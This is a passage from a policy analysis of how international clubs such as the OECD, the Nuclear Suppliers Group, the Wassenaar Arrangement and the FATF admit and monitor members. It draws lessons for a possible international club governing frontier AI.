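The OECD's open-ended criteria are typical of international organisations. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, examined the charters of 322 of them for her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023). Nearly 80% operate as selective clubs, as Khrystia Myhasiuk (2025) notes in a review of the book. In *Who Joins the Club*, Davis (2025) adds that few organisations require a standard review of whether an applicant complies with their rules. Most let members vote on any grounds they like. The OECD is unusually thorough by comparison.

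Davis argues that members use this freedom to admit their friends. In an interview for Genieser's *Members Only*, she compares international organisations to a golf club, where sponsors and social standing matter, rather than a soccer team, which picks players for performance. A Korean official told her that when South Korea wanted to join the OECD in the 1980s, it heard only that the club was exclusive. It joined in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the country had become a democracy. The United States supported its entry even though Korea insisted on limiting how far it would open its financial markets.

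Members of an economic club have two reasons to favour allies. Cooperation makes members richer, and a richer state can afford a stronger army, so each member would rather see its allies benefit than its rivals. Members can also trade admission for help with security. In *The forces of attraction* (2020), Davis and Pratt tested how far these reasons affect membership, using data on 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They left out organisations that accept any state, and counted regional bodies only for states in the relevant region. This gave them 570,695 observations, each recording whether a given state belonged to a given organisation in a given year.

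On average, a state had a formal alliance with 15% of an organisation's members. Raising that share by one standard deviation, to 42%, increased the probability of membership by about six percentage points, from 35% to 41%. An alliance with the member with the largest economy increased the probability by 12 points. Both estimates control for factors including trade with the members, income, democracy and past military disputes. Alliances predicted which states founded an organisation and which joined later, but had no significant effect on which states left.

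Davis and Pratt also estimated how often alliances mattered more than trade. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that each membership decision follows one of two explanations and estimates how many decisions fit each one better. Alliances accounted for 44% of decisions and trade for the rest. The model has no third option, so even if a committee's approval of a country's competition law determined the decision, the model would still assign it to alliances or trade.

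These are averages over very different bodies, from development banks to commodity organisations, so the effect at the OECD could be larger or smaller. Davis and Pratt acknowledge that observational data make it hard to establish causes. In one test, they followed the same pairs of states and organisations over time and found that membership became more likely as a state gained allies among the members. This makes it less likely that a permanent feature of a country, such as its culture, explains the whole pattern. But another change at the same time, such as a new government with a different outlook, could have produced both the alliances and the membership.

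### Objections to Davis's account

Stone (2023), in *Christina L. Davis. 2023. Discriminatory Clubs*, accepts that alliances predict membership well but asks why. Voting the same way at the United Nations also predicts membership well, but a country might vote with the members because it fears the same enemies or because it shares their ideology. These explanations are especially hard to separate at the OECD, where for decades most members were both democracies and American allies. When they admitted Korea, they could have been rewarding its democracy, its alliance with the United States or both.

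Stone also points out that we seldom observe who applied. A state may be missing from a club because the members turned it down or because it never applied. Davis had application dates for the World Trade Organization, where alliances predicted both applying and getting in. Even there, some of the United States' opponents may not have applied because they expected a refusal. For most other organisations, we cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from the members' choices, so we cannot read the 12-point effect as the increase in an applicant's chances of admission.

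A third question is whether the most powerful member decides who joins or all members do. The 12 points for an alliance with the largest economy and the six for alliances in general are not directly comparable, because the first figure compares having that alliance with not having it, while the second is for a rise of one standard deviation. On the same scale, the first effect is only about five points, which fits Stone's observation that the two measures predict membership about equally well. Stone notes, however, that Davis's historical examples almost always depend on what the United States wanted, even in some organisations it did not belong to. France, for example, kept Britain out of the European Economic Community in the 1960s mainly because Britain was so close to the Americans.

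Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, asks why leading states do not instead admit their rivals first. Rivals find it hardest to cooperate elsewhere, so they stand to gain the most from a common organisation. Membership might also restrain a rival, bring its officials into regular contact with their counterparts and give states more to lose from a conflict. Carnegie notes that this argument may apply better to security bodies than to the economic ones Davis mostly studied.

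Admitting a rival is still risky. Once inside, it may grow stronger from the benefits, block decisions, steal secrets or abandon its reforms. Both sides of this argument appeared in the debate over China's entry to the World Trade Organization in 2001. Supporters expected membership to lead China to adopt the trading system's norms, while opponents feared it would create a stronger competitor. Rivalry with China has since intensified, though some argue that it would have come sooner or been worse without the trade ties. We cannot observe what would have happened if China had stayed out.

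Carnegie suggests changing the organisation as well as the applicant. Members could protect confidential information better, set penalties for violations before a rival joins and keep the most sensitive work in smaller groups. For frontier AI, these precautions seem more promising than a values test that excludes China. A safety agreement is largely meant to restrain developers that members do not trust, and the least trusted are likely to be in rival states.

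### Leverage before and after entry

The OECD persuades candidates to rewrite their laws although it has little to give them in return. It does not make loans like the International Monetary Fund or settle trade disputes like the World Trade Organization. Noboru acknowledged that it lacked some of the inducements that other bodies have. Candidates mainly want the standing that comes with membership. Stone says Mexico and Korea joined for the club's prestige and because they expected to pay less interest on their foreign debt. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Southeast Asia's OECD hopefuls* (2026) say Thailand and Indonesia hope to gain credibility, attract investment and make reforms at home harder to reverse.

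OECD members have a good deal of power over a candidate because they can withhold membership until it has passed the last reform. Davis and Pratt write that this leverage is "severely diminished" once the country joins. The new member also gains a veto over most decisions, including the admission of the next candidate.

Reforms can last after a country joins. Repealing a law takes effort, and businesses that have adapted to it may defend it. Governments that wanted the reforms anyway can use accession to overcome opponents at home, and they have little reason to backslide. Backsliding is a greater risk with governments that mainly want the status. Davis expects little reform from them. Members may find it hard to tell the two kinds of government apart while both are passing the laws that the committees ask for.

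The OECD has responded by continuing its checks after countries join. All countries that joined through talks opened since 2007 agreed to report to certain committees after joining, and from Latvia onwards the agreements also provided for public annual summaries. An AI club could go further and make the benefits temporary. For example, it could renew a country's access to confidential incident reports each year only if inspectors had visited its laboratories.

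### States that a values test keeps out

The OECD has not formally ruled out Chinese membership. In 2007 its ministers offered closer cooperation to Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa "with a view to possible membership". These five "Key Partners" take part in OECD policy discussions and surveys without being members. Brazil and Indonesia have since become candidates. Non-members can also adopt individual OECD standards, such as the AI principles.

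China could change its investment rules or competition law to suit the committees, but it could not meet the basic requirement of democracy without replacing its system of government. The prospect of membership therefore gives the OECD almost no influence over China's political system and little over its laws, because changing those laws would not bring China any closer to joining. The Emirates are in a similar position. South Korea did become a democracy before it joined, but the OECD deserves little credit for that because it had not told Korea why it was unwelcome. India already holds competitive elections, so under a values test it still has a reason to work on the other requirements.

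The case for shared values also depends on what the members do together. Noboru's group found that peer reviews rely heavily on trust and common values, but that these matter less when members negotiate rules, because national interests may matter more there. An AI club could reasonably reserve its most sensitive security research for governments that trust one another. Agreeing when a developer must halt a dangerous training run is closer to negotiating rules, and China's participation in that agreement matters more than whether it shares the other members' values.

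## Testing for capacity: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments that control exports have less freedom to choose their partners than the OECD, which can compare its members' tax policies without China. One able supplier outside an export control group can undo the restraint of everyone inside it. Suppose five countries each make a part that some government needs for a secret nuclear weapons programme. If four of them form a group and refuse to sell, but the fifth agrees, the group loses the sale without stopping the buyer, even though it contains 80% of the suppliers. In Gilligan's model of pollution, every cut does some good however many states stay outside, but export controls may do very little until the last important supplier joins.

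Suppliers also compete with one another. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a research centre in Vienna, describes the group's guidelines as a common standard for countries "competing for global market share". A government is more willing to forbid a sale if it expects its rivals to forbid it too.

A group needs more suppliers as members when buyers can easily go elsewhere. Three governments could control most of the advanced chipmaking equipment, but many more countries make machine tools that can shape missile parts.

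The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, and the Wassenaar Arrangement has 42. Wassenaar covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. In both groups, members agree on lists of items to control, and each government then applies the lists through its own export licences. The commitments are not legally binding, and neither group votes on individual sales.

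### What an applicant has to show

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) publishes the factors that members should consider when a government asks to join. The applicant should be able to supply items on the group's lists. It should follow the group's guidelines, enforce them through its own export law and support wider efforts against weapons of mass destruction. It should also be a party in good standing to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or an equivalent agreement. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear activities, which is called full-scope safeguards.

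The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contain a similar list.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Can supply listed items, including items in transit | Produces or exports arms or industrial equipment |
| National controls | Has an export-control law that enforces the guidelines | Has fully effective export controls and uses the group's lists as a reference |
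| Treaties | NPT or an equivalent, with full-scope safeguards where appropriate | NPT and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, among others |
| Decision | Consensus | Consensus |
| Latest admission | Serbia, 2013 | India, 2017 |

The only requirement that tests capacity is the one to supply or produce something, and it is easy to pass. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot fuel their own reactors and import much of what they need. Malta qualifies because the group counts goods in transit, which is reasonable for a country with a busy port, but Malta also has the same veto as the United States. Namibia and Uzbekistan, which both mine a lot of uranium, are not members.

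Estonia, Lithuania and Malta joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, according to the group's *Participants*, and entered the European Union the same year. All 27 EU countries now belong to the group. This fits Davis's argument that states admit their friends, although EU governments also have a practical reason to want one another in the group, because most goods move freely between their countries.

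### A founding group that included France

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to tighten their export rules. The Zangger Committee already coordinated nuclear exports, but its task was to interpret the NPT, which France had refused to sign. The London group did not require its members to belong to the treaty.

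The group needed France because of what French companies could sell. In 1976 France agreed to supply Pakistan with a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. It pulled out of the deal in 1978, the year the group published its first guidelines, which urged restraint in selling such plants. American pressure probably influenced France more than the guidelines did. Still, if France had not been a member, the group's guidelines would not have covered one of the most worrying sales of the decade.

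The founders accepted a weaker rule to secure French participation. France and West Germany would not make full-scope safeguards a condition of every sale, so the first guidelines required inspections only of what a supplier had exported or helped to build. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect the original rule to be weaker when reluctant states help to write it.

The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. By then it was clear that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 the members adopted a second control list to cover such goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear exports to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers. France joined the NPT in the same year. The members were able to adopt a much stricter rule by consensus, but it took fourteen years and a serious scandal for them to do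 so.

The group's members later made an exception for Argentina and Brazil, admitting them in 1994 and 1996, shortly before each joined the NPT. Both had already accepted full-scope safeguards under another agreement, so the members conceded very little. When India applied twenty years later, its supporters could point out that the group had admitted countries outside the NPT before. But India had nuclear weapons and refused full-scope safeguards, and of the earlier cases only France had been in that position.

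### China and its earlier contracts

The 1992 rule does not apply to contracts drawn up by 3 April 1992, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. Governments that joined later could also honour agreements they had made before joining. Without such an exception, some suppliers would have had to break contracts to take part. Russia relied on the exception to build two reactors at Kudankulam in India, under an agreement the Soviet Union had signed in 1988.

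China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It clearly qualified on capacity, since it had already built a reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, and it had belonged to the NPT since 1992. But Pakistan has nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and does not accept full-scope safeguards, so the group's 1992 rule forbids new reactor sales to it. When China joined, it told the other members that it would finish a second reactor at Chashma under an existing contract.

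China then agreed to build a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma. It argued that an agreement with Pakistan from before 2004 also covered them. The United States disagreed, but China built the reactors anyway, followed by two much larger ones in Karachi. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. China has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers all these reactors.

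The rule became weaker in practice, although the members never changed its text for China's benefit. They disagreed about whether China was breaking it and could not settle the question, because any finding would have needed China's consent.

Admitting China was not necessarily a mistake. IAEA inspectors have access to the reactors China built in Pakistan, and before it joined, China had sold Pakistan far more dangerous things, including magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Its exports have been less alarming since, though American pressure and China's own interests may explain that better than membership does.

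The other members had their best opportunity to limit the exception in 2004, before China had a veto. They could have asked for a complete list of its earlier contracts and set an end date for the exception. A frontier-AI club would face the same problem if it exempted models already in training when a state joined. Unless the state had to name those models in advance, its developers could describe almost any later system as a continuation of an earlier project.

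### The exemption for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would cooperate on civilian nuclear power. The group's rules prevented this because India had not joined the NPT and did not accept full-scope safeguards. After three years of American lobbying, the members agreed in September 2008 to exempt India from the safeguards requirement.

In return, India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to IAEA inspection, and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's guidelines. Members may now sell India nuclear items for inspected civilian facilities if the sale meets all the other rules. They report the sales they approve and discuss the arrangement with India at every regular meeting.

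Supporters of the exemption could argue that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection than the old rule had. Critics replied that foreign fuel for civilian reactors would free more of India's own uranium for weapons. They also thought the exemption unfair to countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons, partly in exchange for access to nuclear trade. The group had been founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and the Carnegie Endowment (2016) found that the exemption left its mission against the spread of nuclear weapons unclear.

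The exemption also reduced the members' leverage, because they have little left to offer India in exchange for further concessions. India already had most of the benefits of membership by 2016, according to Reuters' *China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club*. Its access to nuclear trade has continued to improve without membership. *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) reported in July that Australia, a member since 1978, had agreed to sell India uranium.

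### India's application since 2016

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. John Kerry, then the American secretary of state, wrote to the group's members in June that India was a "like-minded" state that deserved admission. Four days later, China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to the group's chair that NPT membership was "one of the prerequisite factors". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* quotes both letters. Kerry's term "like-minded" suggests a values test, which the group's published factors do not include.

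The text supports the American reading rather better. It lists an applicant's treaty commitments among the factors members should consider, and makes none of those factors compulsory. The United States had already made this argument in a paper it circulated in 2011, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. But winning the argument about the text would not have helped India, because every member has a veto and can treat any factor as compulsory. An applicant therefore has to satisfy the strictest reading held by any member.

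China had its own reasons to hold the strictest reading, since it is India's rival and Pakistan's ally. Diplomats told Reuters that Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and Turkey also opposed India's entry. Most opponents objected in principle to admitting a state outside the NPT, and wanted any such admission to follow criteria that applied equally to all states rather than a "tailor-made" solution for an American ally, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The group's meeting in Seoul in June 2016 ended without agreement.

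The order of admission matters a great deal because India, if it joined first, could veto Pakistan's application indefinitely. Rafael Grossi, who had chaired the group, later circulated a draft under which a new member from outside the NPT would promise to join a consensus on the next such applicant. The promise would have been hard to enforce, because the group could not have removed India for breaking it.

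The members have since discussed the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT, and were still using that phrase in 2019, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. India continues to receive statements of support from other countries, including Slovakia (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*), but it was still not a member in 2026.

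There is a reasonable case for keeping India out of the NSG. The Observer Research Foundation's *India's Participation in the NSG* cites Tadeusz Strulak, who chaired the group in 1992, on the importance of admitting states that can export nuclear technology, whatever their position on the NPT. But the paper adds that members also need a common view of proliferation, because they decide everything by consensus. Admitting a capable supplier with different aims immediately extends the group's reach, but may make every later decision harder.

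### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was a small club with demanding rules. Any member could stop another from selling a listed item to the bloc.

CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, since it no longer made sense to base export controls on a conflict between East and West. They wanted a wider group that could deal with arms sales to unstable regions, and Russia was too large an exporter to leave out. Russia joined the negotiations in September 1995, along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The first full meeting, in April 1996, ended without consensus, but 33 states agreed on the founding document that July.

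The new rules required much less of members. Each member decides for itself whether to approve an export, and one member's refusal does not bind the others. If a member approves a sale of a sensitive item that another has refused in the past three years, it only has to notify the others within 60 days. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter on this point, because its members must consult the government that refused a dual-use export before approving the same one. A footnote in Wassenaar's founding document records that Russia and Ukraine treat the munitions list as a reference list.

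The wider membership only partly explains the looser rules. With the Soviet Union gone, CoCom's members no longer agreed on whom to restrict, and they would probably have loosened their rules even without Russia. But admitting Russia directly reduced transparency. Members report arms deliveries and refused licences only for states outside the arrangement, so once Russia joined, they no longer had to report what they sold to it.

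### India inside Wassenaar and China outside

India joined Wassenaar in December 2017, eighteen months after its failure in Seoul. Wassenaar's admission factors also include adherence to the NPT, but NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the requirement as belonging to the treaty or acting in accordance with it, which leaves room for India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and Turkey are all members, and each could have blocked India but did not.

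China does not belong to Wassenaar, to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which India joined in 2016, or to the Australia Group on chemical and biological exports, which India joined in 2018. India has therefore joined all four main supplier groups except the one where China has a veto. This is strong evidence that China's opposition was decisive, but the other five may also have cared more about the NPT in a nuclear group than in one for tanks and lasers.

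China's absence leaves a large gap in Wassenaar's reach. The Arms Control Association names China, Belarus and Israel as major arms exporters outside the group. If capacity were the only test, China should have joined long ago. But the United States and its allies also use export controls to slow China's military development, and as a member, China could veto new controls on the technology it most wants to buy. An AI club would face the same problem if it tried both to agree safety rules with China and to restrict China's supply of chips.

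### Russia's use of the veto since 2022

For most of Wassenaar's history, members updated the control lists every year. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several additions that other members wanted, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

Members have continued technical work on less contentious items. In December 2025 they revised the entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). These changes are useful, but they do little about advanced chips or quantum computers.

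Russia has also been obstructing the admission of new members for some time, according to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The document states that Montenegro meets all the conditions for joining. Montenegro is an interested party and the group's deliberations are confidential, so its account is hard to check. The account is consistent with the chair's statement, which mentions only that members "reviewed the progress" of applications.

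Disputes have also disrupted the other groups that decide by consensus. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, records that the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on a chair for its 2026 plenary, so Argentina is filling in until the end of the year. In 2025, the group again failed to agree on a public statement. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary that year because of a dispute over its chair. Nine EU countries have long been waiting to join it.

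The other Wassenaar members cannot easily remove Russia. The founding document has no procedure for expelling a member and requires consensus for all decisions. Russia would not vote for its own removal and has no wish to leave, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls. Membership gives Russia international status and lets it veto proposals that might harm its interests. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes no expulsion procedure either, whereas the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia in 2023.

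### Matching controls outside the group

Members that wanted the blocked controls have adopted them in national law. Members' experts had already discussed the technical definitions at Wassenaar, so governments could copy much of the text. Several European countries, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom introduced controls on quantum computers or chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 2024. Some used identical thresholds for quantum computers, starting at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

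The United States published its own version in September 2024, covering quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some other technologies. It also waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. The waiver works like an admission rule, although there is no club to join. A country qualifies by putting equivalent controls into law, which is a commitment test, and gains easier trade with the United States. American officials decide which countries qualify and can take a country off the list without asking anyone else.

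The EU took longer because its members share a single list of dual-use goods, which normally follows decisions in the international groups. According to the EEAS, some member states first added the blocked items to their national lists. In June 2025 they agreed that a uniform EU control was feasible and necessary, and in September the European Commission added the items to the common list. SIPRI confirms that a growing number of states adopted controls this way during 2025.

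Governments had already restricted chips outside Wassenaar for a different reason. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make equipment that American companies cannot fully replace, introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. Wassenaar's founding document rules out action "against any state or group of states", so it would have been an awkward place to negotiate these measures even without Russia.

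By 2026 export controls had two layers. Wassenaar maintains the older, wider list, which Russia and India also agreed to, while groups of like-minded members control newer technologies through national and EU law. Hamamoto, in *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain*, a guide on a Japanese company's website, describes the second layer as a set of workarounds that differ between the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. An exporter has to check each of them. These governments have no common duty to report the sales they refuse, so a buyer turned away in one country may find it easier to try another.

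The workaround does little to restrain suppliers that choose not to copy the controls. If Wassenaar adopted a control, all 42 members would have agreed to apply it, at least on paper. When countries rely on matching national laws instead, each government can wait to see what its competitors do. This approach works best for chipmaking equipment, because a few allied countries make most of the advanced machines. It would work much less well for a technology that India or South Africa could also supply.

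SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the older groups and took this as a sign that many states still value them. The members other than Russia could in principle close a group and open a new one, as CoCom's members did. They would then have to persuade countries such as India and Turkey to follow them, and they would lose Russia's commitment to the existing lists. That commitment may not be worth much while Russia is at war, but it would be hard to obtain again.

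### Each new member brings another veto

Under a consensus rule, each new member gains a veto over future rules, future members and usually its own removal. Enlarging the group can cause many more proposals to fail, even if every member is reasonable. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to any given proposal, a group of seven, the number that first met in London, would adopt 93% of proposals, while a group of 48 would adopt 62%.

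In practice, who the members are matters more than how many there are. Suppose 41 members each object to one proposal in a thousand, and one hostile member objects to half of all proposals. The group adopts 48% of proposals. Removing the hostile member would raise that to 96%, while removing ten of the cooperative members would barely change it.

Founders cannot always predict which members will become hostile. In 1995 Russia was cooperating with the West on arms control, and excluding it would have left out one of the world's largest arms exporters. Its veto did not become a serious obstacle to new controls for more than 25 years. No admission test could have reliably predicted this, but the founders could have written a rule for suspending a member or let a large majority update the technical lists.

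The veto also protects what the members have already agreed. Russia can block the United States from adding an item to the Wassenaar lists, but it cannot remove one without American consent. This is an advantage when technology changes slowly. Many of the materials and machines needed for a nuclear weapons programme are the same as in the 1990s, so an old list is still useful. A list of dangerous AI capabilities from even three years ago would miss much of what matters now, so an AI club that could not update its tests would soon be enforcing obsolete ones.

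The capacity test makes this problem worse because it favours the states whose vetoes are most dangerous. A major supplier has more commercial and military interests at stake than a minor one, and is harder for the other members to ignore. For frontier AI, China and the United States would be the first to pass any capacity test, and each would have strong reasons to block rules that hurt its own developers. A club needs both as members, so it should be careful about which decisions require unanimity.

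### States that follow the rules without a vote

To become an adherent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a government writes to the head of the IAEA to declare that it will follow the guidelines. It then applies the same lists as the members but has no say in changing them. If the members tighten a rule, an adherent can refuse to follow the new version but cannot block it.

Governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have some reasons to adhere to its guidelines. A 2004 United Nations resolution requires all states to control exports that could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and the group's lists save them from writing their own. Adhering may also reassure foreign companies that want to sell them sensitive technology. Governments must also have adhered to the guidelines before they can be considered for membership, according to the group's *Adherence*. That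 incentive has weakened because the group has admitted no new members since 2013.

The main disadvantage is that the group plays no part in verifying a declaration of adherence. It also offers adherents no rights or privileges in return. The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, has proposed that the group promote adherence more actively, for instance by having its chair meet interested governments at the IAEA's annual conference. This could bring in more declarations, but members still wouldn't know whether the new adherents were enforcing the rules.

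The EU has a stronger form of adherence. Its law applies the lists of the Missile Technology Control Regime in all 27 member states, including the nine that cannot get into the regime. The European Commission can take those nine to court if they don't comply, so their compliance does not depend on a voluntary letter. They lose influence and information by being excluded, but their exclusion leaves little gap in the controls. Few countries outside the EU would accept a comparable authority over their exports.

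India has an unusual position between adherent and member. It follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and can buy from members, but it has no veto over their rules, and members regularly review the arrangement. Any supplier that lost confidence in India could stop its own sales without the group's agreement. An AI club could offer India or the Emirates similar terms, with access to chips in return for inspections of their data centres. China would be much less likely to accept a position without a vote, and its developers are too important for the club to rely on an unverified declaration.

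## Testing for commitment: the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks almost every country, including many that it would not admit as members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, does not check what governments do after they write to say that they adhere to its guidelines. The G7 governments set up the FATF in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from passing their profits through banks, and its members later extended its work to terrorist financing and the funding of weapons of mass destruction. *FATF*, a web page by ESAAMLG, the task force's partner body for eastern and southern Africa, describes it as a "policy-making body" that tries to generate the political will for new laws.

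The FATF's standards are 40 recommendations, which are not legally binding. They include making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and giving police the means to seize criminal money. Members care whether other countries follow them because criminals look for the weakest checks. If a London bank turns a trafficker away, he can open an account somewhere laxer and send the money to London later. Export control groups face a similar problem with suppliers outside the group, and usually try to solve it by admitting them. The FATF has instead kept its membership small and applied its standards to non-members too.

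### The steps to membership

The FATF first tests a candidate's capacity. The candidate has to be strategically important, which members judge partly by its population, GDP and the size of its banking sector, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. A small country therefore has little chance of joining, even if its laws are excellent. Iceland and Luxembourg are members, but both joined in the FATF's first few years.

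The candidate then makes a political commitment, in which a minister promises in writing to support the recommendations, undergo an evaluation and report on progress afterwards. The FATF sends its president and several heads of delegation to meet ministers, members of parliament and officials. The visitors try to find out whether the government is sincere and whether the country could pass an evaluation within three years. They pay particular attention to a few essential recommendations, such as those on customer checks and on making terrorist financing a crime.

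If the visit goes well, the members may invite the country to attend meetings as an observer. If not, they may appoint a contact group to advise on when the country will be ready. The last step is a peer review, which the FATF calls a mutual evaluation. Experts from several governments spend more than a year on it, so it makes sense to check a candidate's size and political will first.

The Task Force used to require more of countries before they became candidates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2017), a country had to have already made money laundering a crime and required its banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions. Under the present policy, a country can make some of these changes while it is a candidate, when the members have the most influence over it.

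None of the steps tests whether the candidate is a democracy. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010, and both undergo the same evaluations as the United States. The Emirates take part through the Gulf Cooperation Council, which has its own seat. All three states that might apply to a frontier-AI club have therefore accepted foreign inspection of a sensitive industry. Bank supervision is much less secret than AI research, but China's membership shows that it does not reject peer review on principle.

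### Indonesia's entry in 2023

Indonesia easily met the requirement of strategic importance. It has more than 270 million people and was the only G20 country outside the FATF. The members made it an observer in June 2018 and adopted its evaluation in February 2023 (FATF, 2023). They reviewed its progress again in June, according to VOI's *Entering The Anti-Money Laundering Organization, Sri Mulyani* (2023), and admitted it that October as the 40th member.

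Indonesia was still completing reforms under an action plan based on the evaluation, and the FATF (2023) explained that members had relied on the country's "strong political commitment to complete the remaining items". They accepted a promise in place of part of what the evaluation was supposed to prove. Members had been a little stricter with Saudi Arabia. After its evaluation in June 2018, the FATF (2018) reported that Saudi Arabia still had to meet the membership requirements and had drawn up an action plan for doing so. It joined a year later.

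President Joko Widodo expected membership to increase investors' trust in Indonesia's financial system, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia Becomes Full Member of FATF* (2023). The OECD's candidates want much the same thing. However, admitting a country before it has finished its reforms is less risky for the FATF than for the OECD, because if the new member stops trying, the FATF can put it on a public list of deficient jurisdictions as well as publish an unfavorable report.

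### How forty members reach two hundred jurisdictions

The FATF's 40 members are 38 countries and territories and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards, according to the FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*. Most belong to one of nine regional bodies. Nigeria, for example, belongs to the one for West Africa. These bodies evaluate their own members, so a country that could never join the FATF still has to let foreign experts examine its laws and institutions.

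In an evaluation, the experts first compare the country's laws with each of the 40 recommendations. They then visit the country and judge how well the system works, using eleven outcomes such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. They grade each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. Building a record of convictions takes a government much longer than passing a law, which it can copy from another country in a few weeks.

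Neighbours might go easy on one another in evaluations, but in October 2023 the FATF agreed on a single set of procedures for all evaluating bodies, and reports are reviewed for quality and consistency before publication. The regional bodies also apply pressure. In 2025 MONEYVAL, the European body, had Czechia, Georgia and Slovakia under special procedures because each had moderate shortcomings on one important recommendation (FATF, 2025).

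Poor results lead to a further review. Under the thresholds in the FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country can qualify by scoring low on at least six of the eleven outcomes, or by scoring low or moderate on at least nine, with two or more of them low. The country then has a year to improve. If it has not done enough by then, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and places it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

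The FATF asks other countries to punish only those on its "black list", not those on the grey list. The black list has held the same three countries since 2022. In October 2026 the FATF again called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restrictions on dealings with their banks, and for extra checks on transactions with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

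### South Africa on the grey list

South Africa has been a member of the FATF since 2003. Its evaluation, published in October 2021, found serious weaknesses in law and enforcement after years of large-scale corruption at state-owned companies. The government had a year to improve, during which it prepared amendments to several laws. The president signed them in December 2022. The FATF acknowledged the progress but put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 because most of the remaining problems were in enforcement.

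The action plan had 22 items. South Africa had to show, for example, that its police were using financial intelligence more, that officials could quickly find out who really owned a company, and that prosecutors were bringing more cases of serious money laundering. South Africa had completed 20 items by February 2025. The last two concerned investigations and prosecutions, which usually take much longer than legislation. FATF assessors visited that summer to check that the changes were real and likely to last. In October the members removed South Africa from the list, together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (FATF, 2025).

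| Jurisdiction | Joined the grey list | Left it | FATF member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | October 2021 | June 2024 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | March 2022 | February 2024 | Only through the Gulf Cooperation Council |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | Yes |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | No |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | No |

These countries took between 23 months and three years to get off the list, and others take longer. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FATF warned Vietnam, on the list since 2023, about its slow progress. AI changes a great deal in three years. If an AI club used the same procedure, a laboratory that failed an evaluation in 2023 might have replaced its models several times before anyone confirmed that its safety practices had improved.

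### Whether listing speeds up new laws

Grey-listing carries no official penalty, yet governments work hard to avoid it. The political scientist Julia Morse argues that they do so because banks and investors penalize listed countries. In her account, banks and investors treat the list as a warning and move money out of those countries. Domestic banks then find it harder to do business abroad and lobby their government for the laws the FATF wants, according to a UCLA summary of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

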